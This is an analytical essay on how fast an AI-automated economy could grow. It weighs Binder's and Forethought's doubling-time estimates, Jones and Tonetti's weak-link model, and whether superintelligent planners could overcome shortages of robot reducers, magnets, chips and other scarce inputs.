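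An economy that makes its own equipment grows at the pace of its average input as long as every input can expand. An input with a fixed supply still sets a ceiling, unless engineers find a substitute. Binder thinks oil is the one natural resource that would truly run short, and that cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would keep growing, but its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

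### Binder's estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to 398 American industries. He assumed that AI could do all human work but that production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017. Each industry in his model pays for robots and computing instead of wages. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour earns back its cost in about six weeks.

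The economy takes much longer than six weeks to double, because it must also double its steelworks, power stations and machine shops.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free, and plants keep their present hours | 14 months |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 15 months |
| Plants run at the highest rate they could sustain in a national emergency | 11 months |
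| Mining needs twice as much equipment, and new equipment takes time to enter service | 14 months |

Binder estimates that the economy will double every 20 months if it reinvests only half its output. He also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change growth significantly. But in his more detailed calculation, at present working hours, the doubling time lengthens from about 15 months to just over two years if robots are ten times as expensive and each job needs ten times as much computing.

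The last row of the table assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The economy of robots and machine tools shows how such a delay works. If equipment takes half a year to enter service, each industry must order today what it will need in half a year, when its output will be e^(0.5g) times as large. The growth rate then has to satisfy

g × e^(0.5g) = 0.89

which gives 0.64. A six-month delay therefore adds less than four months to the doubling time, raising it from 9.4 months to 13. A one-year delay raises it to 16.

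### The first doubling

The United States can't grow at that rate at first, because most of its output is consumer goods and services. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries, choosing investments to reach fast growth as soon as possible without reducing anyone's present consumption.

Machinery and metals double within months in the model, since today's output is tiny compared with what a fast-growing economy needs. Energy grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, and finds that energy output doubles in about four years and again in another two.

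| Most of its output the economy will reinvest | Delay before new equipment works | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 | 8.5 |

All these cases assume that plants run at their emergency rate. A six-month delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, far more than it adds to a doubling in steady growth. One explanation is that the economy has to build in stages. It needs machine tools before it can equip new factories, and it needs those factories before it can make enough turbines and transformers. The delay therefore occurs three or four times.

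Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials saves a few months at most.

Binder's model has about 20 million robots in the fourth year. If their number is doubling at least once a year by then, factories are making at least ten million a year. That roughly matches the forecast of ten million humanoids a year, but about a year later than the forecast requires, even though the model's first year begins only when AI can do all human work.

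### Forethought's two estimates

In 2025, Forethought reached a similar figure for robots with much simpler arithmetic. Its first estimate compares what American manufacturers produce with the physical capital they own. In 2022 they produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Forethought believed that better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, which gives a doubling time of a year or less.

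The second estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raised this to one or two years to account for the need to build new factories quickly, then halved it because AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's cost.

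The payback calculation is the weaker of the two, and Forethought gives it less weight. It shows that investors would want more robots, but they couldn't buy more reducers than had been made. The wage would also fall as robots became common. After all the adjustments, Forethought expected early doublings to take "on the order of a few years", which is less precise than its headline figure of one year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

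Unlike Binder, Forethought expected growth to speed up as robot makers gained experience. It estimated that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

### Inputs the tables hide

Even data divided into 398 industries are far too coarse to show a single-source part. If a statistician merged the hard-to-make part with machine tools, the part would make up about 1% of the combined industry. If its supply then stopped growing, the merged figures would look almost normal at first, although the economy would soon be unable to use its new machines.

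Merging industries doesn't necessarily make growth look too fast. With free labour and present working hours, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.61 a year using 398 industries and 0.57 using 71. Dividing the economy into more industries can therefore raise the average, but it doesn't help identify a ceiling on growth.

The tables leave out humanoids, for example, because the United States had no humanoid industry in 2017. Binder instead represents the industry as a mixture of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Reducers and roller screws have no separate entries, so his model can't be used to confirm or contradict Denain and Rivière's component ceilings, even though the robot numbers are similar.

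Advanced chips raise the same problem. A reader of Binder's series objected that chip-making is so complex and slow to expand that more spending might not be enough, and that it could become the bottleneck after several doublings, if not at the first. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's physical capital, and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. He added that he had not studied chips in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

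The three-industry economy provides a test of Binder's reply. Suppose equipment for making the hard-to-make part takes three years to enter service, while everything else works at once. Growth falls from 0.82 to 0.63 a year, and the doubling time rises from 10 months to 13. Binder is therefore right about steady growth, but only if the part's makers always order equipment for the output they will need in three years, which is 6.6 times what they make today. If no such equipment is on order when growth begins, the economy gets no extra parts for three years, however much it spends.

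Chip-making also depends on one firm, ASML. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that no other company makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It also argues that engineers have to run real wafers through a plant to learn why chips fail, so even a perfect analyst would have to wait for results. ASML can expand, and others might learn to copy its machines, so its machines are a slow input more than a fixed one, though Binder's tables don't show how slow.

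In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt found that a shortage of skilled workers would probably keep chip factories from supplying more than 10³⁶ operations of AI computing in total by 2034, though they still thought a large expansion plausible. Binder assumes that robots and AI can do the skilled work, which removes this limit from the model.

### When human work is the scarce input

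Jones and Tonetti treat human work as the weakest link. In their model, production takes many tasks, and firms use either machines or people for each one, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so if people still do one task slowly, it holds back all the others.

A simple case shows how strong this effect is. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changed, output would be

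(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

times as large, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

To estimate how fast the remaining human tasks disappear, the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had done in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Output statistics then imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and the gap was 9.5 points in the computer industry.

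Jones and Tonetti simulated the future with each of these gaps. Better machines raise output, which pays for more research, which improves the machines again.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

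Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy, but it shows that the model has no limit on how fast income can grow once people are no longer needed. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

The simulations are sensitive to uncertain inputs. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a newer version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raised the 2040 growth rate in the faster case to 13%, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than six years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) cites an essay by Jones for the view in its title, but that view describes only the slower case.

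Binder's answer to the weak-link argument is that workers can switch tasks. If people still had to do one in 20 of their present tasks, workers freed from the other 19 could move to the one that remained, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The table of gains above leaves those workers out. But his answer assumes that a former lorry driver can do whatever task remains. It is also weaker if he means one in 20 of all tasks. By ChatGPT's count, people now do only 19% of tasks, so moving everyone into the last 5% would provide about four times as many workers per task, not 20 times.

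### Automation or physical supply?

Most replies to Jones and Tonetti dispute their assumptions about automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to an early version of their work in which AI made output only 4% higher by 2040. He points out that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the population.

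These criticisms are reasonable, and the first fits what happened with neon and nylon-12, where a shortage drew effort to the scarce input. Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them, and he gives no growth rate of his own. Digital workers would also do little for manual tasks until robots could use the digital workers' knowledge.

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. It interprets the slower simulation as delaying this until the 2040s or later, and thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement. Once robots reach that level, it expects the weak links to be physical, such as energy, and argues that the elasticity between tasks will no longer matter.

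That last claim is too strong. Energy and machines are complements too, so a power shortage would hold back a robot factory just as a shortage of workers does. But robots can relieve a power shortage by building power stations, whereas the number of people can't be increased on demand.

The two models agree more than their growth rates suggest. Binder assumes full automation, which also leads to explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. Vasco Grilo, introducing a repost of an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), wrote that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Jones and Tonetti treat capital as one interchangeable good, so their model contains no reducers or chip-printing machines either.

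| Disagreement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| When robots will match people at general physical work | Automation |
| Whether a few tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest | Automation |
| Whether research will concentrate on the scarcest tasks | Automation |
| Whether skilled staff will limit chip factories | Automation at first, then physical supply |
| Whether advanced chips can expand as fast as everything else | Physical supply |
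| How long power stations and factories take to build | Physical supply |

The models also differ in that Binder counts physical output, while Jones and Tonetti count GDP. If factories make ten times as many goods and the price of each falls by 90%, spending on goods doesn't change. Ten million humanoids at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, or roughly 0.3% of world output. Slow GDP growth is therefore very weak evidence of whether factories can build that many.

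The physical disagreements matter more for a three-year forecast, especially those about how long new capacity takes to build. Binder calls a few years' delay in adopting AI a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AI will arrive, but a delay that long would take up the entire period of the humanoid forecast.

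## Judging whether superintelligent planners could get round a shortage

A *superintelligence*, an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, might not be limited to today's products and methods. It could design a robot that doesn't need the missing part, find another material to make the part from, or find out which of thousands of suppliers had a suitable machine standing idle. If it did this fast enough, shortages would end within weeks, and today's limits on component supply would be a poor guide to how many robots the world could build.

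Sceptics reply that thinking takes up only part of the time a shortage lasts. Someone also has to test the new part, build the tools to make it, and persuade customers or governments to approve it.

### The case for the planners

*AI 2027* describes one planned buildout. By mid-2028 in the scenario, the United States and China have set up special economic zones where an AI acts as central planner and officials waive red tape. The AI directs factory construction in detail, instructing human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Companies convert existing factories to make robots that the AI designed to be better and cheaper than current ones, and those robots help build the next factories.

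By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month. If these were typical humanoids, they would need 24 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. The AI would have to remove most of the reducers from the robots' design or expand reducer production enormously within months.

An engineer argues more generally in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* that machines such as hospital MRI scanners might become much cheaper and quicker to produce if skilled work became free. A scanner often costs more than $1 million, largely because skilled people make its specialised equipment in small numbers. The engineer took the cost breakdown from a chatbot and didn't trust its exact figures, but the argument probably applies to precision grinding machines too.

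Binder's first estimates assumed the production methods of 2017. In the third part of his series, he lets the economy use any method that exists or once existed, and the doubling time falls from about a year to between four and eight months. Part of the reduction comes from leaving out offices and drivers' cabs, and part comes from using more labour and less equipment. In his illustration, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers uses less equipment per ton than a 2017 mill with five, so the older design is better once robots make labour cheap.

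The workshops that made brake valves after the Aisin fire also used extra labour in place of specialised machines. But a robot industry can't replace machines with robot labour until it has plenty of robots, which would happen late in a three-year buildout.

In part five, Binder asks what kinds of robot an automated economy would need. He sorts the tasks in heavy industry and finds that only about a third require movement and manual dexterity. More than half would disappear or need no body. The rest are operating machines such as cranes, which an AI could do through added sensors, and inspecting things or reading instruments.

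Even for manual work, Binder thinks simple grippers and tools mounted directly on an arm would usually be good enough, which would eliminate the need for the reducers in humanlike fingers. He guesses that a few percent of tasks are beyond today's machines, such as routing loose cables or working by touch where nothing is visible. He did not assess every task separately, so the true share could be higher.

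If Binder is right, a planner short of reducers might build automated cranes and wheeled arms instead of humanoids. Physical production could then grow very fast even if the forecast of ten million humanoids a year was wrong.

Some readers thought Forethought's estimate of about a year for early doublings was too slow. One wrote that it underrated superintelligence, and another guessed that it implied a pace two to four times slower than *AI 2027*'s. Their main disagreement with Forethought was about how much an AI would learn from each robot it built. One of the note's authors suggested that an AI might learn ten times as much as people do. The AI would then need only 10 billion robots to reach a growth rate that people would reach with 100 billion, but its later progress would follow the same curve.

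The critic expected the AI's advantage to keep growing. The critic argued that engineers who understand physics can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, while ancient builders might have failed a thousand times first. Neither side has data on superintelligence, but forecasters can measure how many designs fail before one works, as the bridge example suggests.

The Forethought paper also notes that the estimate assumes an economy that reinvests all its output. At today's reinvestment rate of about 20%, each doubling would take five times as long.

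### Scattered knowledge and slow institutions

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners can't run an economy well because much of the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot. A machine operator may know that one grinder drifts out of tolerance on hot afternoons but never have written it down. In *Would AI-enabled communism work* (Khaleej Times), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". If that is true, even a superintelligent planner would lack many of the facts it needed.

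Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could weaken this objection by recording local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and by processing far more information at once. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that AI may centralise power as a result. The argument rests on a theoretical model, so it can't show how much shop-floor knowledge an AI would capture. The glasses in *AI 2027* could presumably capture some of it, since they could be used to watch workers as well as instruct them.

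Suppliers and buyers may also have reasons to mislead a planner. American agencies exaggerated their steel needs during the Second World War, and a reducer maker might hide spare capacity to get a better price. An AI that could inspect every machine would notice the spare capacity, but the reducer maker would first have to give it access.

Even good plans need people to carry them out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. Their view allows for very large effects, since Narayanan and Kapoor class both AI and electricity as "normal" technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

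They also don't treat institutions as fixed. If clinical trials hold up a new drug, they ask how to speed up the trials. Carmakers did something similar when they agreed on shared tests for nylon-12 substitutes, which required a few meetings but no new chemistry.

Organisational change seems most likely to be the bottleneck where many parties have to agree. A company that designs its own joints and runs its own factory can adopt an AI's redesign as soon as its managers trust it, but one that needs consent from suppliers, regulators and a foreign government will have to wait for the slowest of them.

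Checking whether work can be trusted also takes time. A reader replying to the engineer's essay on automation pointed out that AI generated 30% of Google's code but had made coding only 10% faster, and attributed the difference to the work of choosing tasks and checking results. The figures date from about 2025 and AI now writes much more code, but checking a gearbox takes longer than checking software because someone has to build the gearbox first.

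### Where the months go in a substitution

Replacing a scarce part involves five stages, and faster thinking helps much more with some than with others.

| Stage | What happens | What faster thinking can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Engineers look for another part or material | Cut months to days if existing knowledge contains the answer |
| Design | They redraw the joint and rewrite its software | Cut months to days |
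| Testing | They run samples until the samples pass or fail | Avoid bad designs and plan better tests, but not make steel wear out naturally any sooner |
| Tooling | Toolmakers build moulds, cutters and fixtures | Simplify the tools, though machines still have to cut them |
| Approval | Customers and regulators decide | Prepare better evidence, but not make the decision |

Suppose a robot maker needs 12 months to replace a scarce reducer: 4 for search and design, 5 for testing and 3 for tooling. It approves the new part itself the day the work is finished.

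| Change | Search and design | Testing | Tooling | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Thinking is 10 times as fast | 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Thinking is instant | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Thinking is instant and tests take half as long | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law:

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + time for everything else

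An AI that thinks ten times as fast as people saves 3.6 months, and an infinitely fast one saves only 0.4 months more. To save much more, it has to shorten the physical stages too. It might halve the testing time by using heavier loads, or by simulating the joint well enough that customers accept a shorter test.

It could also order the tools before the tests end. If the 2.5 months of testing and 3 months of tooling start together, the whole substitution takes 3 months. But if the part fails its tests, the tools are useless. A company could reduce this risk by testing four designs and ordering tools for all of them. If each design has a 50% chance of passing, independently of the others, there is a 94% chance that at least one will work. A company losing billions of dollars in robot sales might gladly pay for the four sets of tools.

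These calculations assume that people would get the design right on the first attempt. If two designs fail before a third passes, and each needs five months of tests, testing takes 15 months. A designer who succeeds the first time saves ten months, far more than instant thinking would save. This is the best argument that superintelligence would help with physical engineering, and it depends more on the AI's judgement than on its speed.

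Cutting a substitution from 12 months to 5.5 saves 6.5 months. Output would have to double about that often to reach the forecast of ten million humanoids a year, so one such saving could make up for one lost doubling, but reaching the forecast takes more than five doublings.

The new part also has to be available in large numbers. Better management might help by getting more out of existing plants. Forethought estimated that AI direction could double each worker's output and that better-run firms could gain another factor of three. But it thought growing six times as fast was too optimistic, because new factories are hard to build quickly. Even if every reducer plant produced six times as much, the ceiling would rise only from 500,000 humanoids a year to 3 million. A sixfold gain is also unlikely in grinding, where output depends more on the machine's speed than the worker's.

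Delays matter more as everything else gets faster, as Binder also found. In the earlier example of an economy that makes only robots and machine tools, halving the equipment each industry needs would double the growth rate if new equipment could be used immediately. If it takes six months to enter service, the growth rate rises by only about 60%. Binder assumes that AI could eliminate the time spent on regulation and match the fastest construction on record, but he still allows time for concrete to harden and for chip plants to refine their processes until their chips work.

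*AI 2027* includes a similar limit on AI research. At one point, 300,000 copies of an AI each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but they speed up progress only about 50-fold because they don't have enough computing power for their experiments.

### Materials that AI has proposed

The search stage has already become much faster. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, scored compounds from large databases by how likely a laboratory was to be able to make them. They tried to make 16 and succeeded with 7, completing all the experiments in three days.

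An automated laboratory called the A-Lab has worked on a larger scale. Its robots synthesize compounds, and software uses X-ray patterns to identify what formed and adjust the next attempt. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, the laboratory made 36 of 57 target compounds (63%) in 17 days. The original count was 40, but a correction in 2026 classed four of those as inconclusive. The correction also clarified that "new" meant new to the system that predicted the materials, so other chemists may already have made some of them.

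*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a prediction as a success only if the predicted structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. Few experiments have tested predictions by this standard across many combinations of elements, so the rates of 44% and 63% may not apply to new materials.

There is some reason to expect lower rates. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared five collections of computed materials with crystals that chemists had made, and all five differed from the real crystals. The proposals from MatterGen, a generative AI model, were the closest, so the problem isn't specific to AI. An unfamiliar structure could be a real discovery or something no laboratory can make.

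A compound that forms may still be useless. Suppose 44% of candidates form, and one in 50 of those is a strong magnet that can withstand the heat of a motor. A laboratory would need to try about 114 candidates, on average, to find one. At Prein and colleagues' pace of 16 in three days, that would take about three weeks. The laboratory would then have a few grams of powder, while a robot maker needs tons of finished magnets that have passed endurance tests.

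Several groups are looking for magnets without rare earths. Ames National Laboratory in the United States is combining AI with physics to find them, according to AZoM's *Securing America’s Critical Mineral Supply Through Physics-Informed AI* (2026). The Munich start-up alqem is using AI to search for magnets made from abundant elements, as its chief executive explains in the interview *AI instead of rare earths*.

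Niron Magnetics, the company closest to large-scale production, started from a much older discovery. It makes magnets from iron nitride, which contains no rare earths, and lists robotics among its markets. *Niron Magnetics to build $1.8bn manufacturing campus in Alabama* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the company plans a large plant in Dothan. An earlier, smaller plant in Minnesota had not opened when the company announced the new one, according to Investing News Network's *Niron Magnetics to Build US$1.8 Billion Alabama Plant* (2026).

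| Material | Stage reached | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Prein and colleagues' 7 compounds | Laboratory samples | Computer prediction |
| The A-Lab's 36 compounds | Laboratory samples | Computer prediction |
| Magnets sought by Ames and alqem | Search for candidates | AI, if they succeed |
| Niron's iron nitride magnets | Large plant planned | Laboratory work published in 1972 |

Physicists reported iron nitride's unusually strong magnetism more than fifty years ago, so the search stage ended long before anyone planned a large factory. Much of the delay probably came from the difficulty of making the material in bulk, and some from the lack of urgency while neodymium magnets were easy to buy. A superintelligence might have worked out bulk production much sooner, and a shortage would create the urgency. But Niron's example shows that a robot maker would save little time if AI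 sped up only the search.

### Redesigned robots and supply planning

Robot makers are already simplifying their designs. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, an article based on a commercial patent database, describes patents by the American company Figure AI for a humanoid whose 42 actuators use only seven designs. A supplier would have to test and tool up for seven designs instead of as many as 42. The robot still needs 42 actuators, though, so the change saves time but few reducers. Another Figure patent removes the actuator that bends the trunk and has the robot bend at the hips instead, which saves only about 2% of the actuators.

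Motors without rare earths are further along than robot makers' patents suggest. The article counts 280 patents by the appliance maker Gree and 107 by LG on one type of motor that needs no permanent magnets, which the two companies developed for air-conditioner compressors. It found that every major humanoid still uses neodymium magnets. Patents are weak evidence of what works in a factory, but here the search for a design seems to be largely over. The remaining work is to make such a motor light enough for a robot's arm and then test it, so a faster search would help very little.

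Toyota can already use its supplier map to assess how a disaster affects its supply in half a day. A superintelligence could save at most that half day of assessment, and finding another source of chips could still take months.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Supply planning includes both. A computer can check a plan for sharing 10,000 gears among five factories, so AI planners should do this very well. Judging whether a new supplier will keep its promises is more open-ended, and the company may not learn the answer until the delivery is due.

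The quickest gains may come from fixing defects. If 40% of a supplier's gear sets fail inspection, an AI that found the cause could raise usable output by two thirds without new machines. Tesla's suppliers could use such help well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Three harder cases

Some inputs have no near-equivalent. Helium is an element, so no chemist can design a replacement with all the same properties. A planner can still reduce how much helium factories need to buy. If an AI helps a chip plant raise its helium recovery from 80% to 95%, the plant's purchases fall by three quarters. This saving is nearly as good as a substitute if the supply has halved, but it can't keep the plant running for long if the supply stops completely.

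A shortage of machines that only one firm can build would be harder still to get round. Building ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines takes experience that the company and its suppliers have gained over decades. The planner's best chance is probably to help ASML expand, because ASML already has the drawings, the suppliers and the people who know why a machine fails. If ASML shared these, other firms could begin copying its machines, much as 62 companies copied Aisin's valves. But the valves took days to make, and a chip-printing machine contains many parts that are hard to make. If ASML refused to share, the planner would have to rediscover by experiment whatever ASML had never published.

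A government's refusal is a different kind of problem because the government can respond to each workaround. If a robot maker switches to motors with less dysprosium, the exporting country can restrict neodymium. The robot maker has to return to the search stage after each new restriction. *AI 2027* largely avoids this difficulty because the governments in its scenario waive their own rules and come to trust the AI's advice.

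A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would have more reason to withhold magnets. A very persuasive AI might negotiate a deal quickly, but the other government would probably have AI advisers too. More capable AI would therefore not necessarily shorten an export ban.

### Observations that would favour each side

The dispute is partly about AI that doesn't exist yet, but present-day factories can provide some evidence.

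| What to measure | Result that would favour the planners | Result that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a new magnet's first laboratory sample to a motor maker's approval | Under a year | Several years, even though discovery takes weeks |
| Failed designs before a new robot joint passes its tests | Falls to one or none | Stays the same while each design takes less time |
| Reducers made per grinding machine | Doubles within a year or two | Rises slowly, so output depends on new machines |
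| Reducers in each widely used robot | Falls well below 22 without much loss of ability | Stays near 22, or rises as hands improve |
| Time to approve a new supplier or grant an export licence | Falls to days | Remains several months |

The number of failed designs is probably the most informative measure, because it shows whether AI is reducing physical testing as well as thinking time. Optimus's hands could provide an early case. Musk expects fixing them to take until about the end of 2027. If Tesla finishes much sooner because AI-designed hands pass their durability tests at the first attempt, the five months of testing in the example would be too pessimistic.
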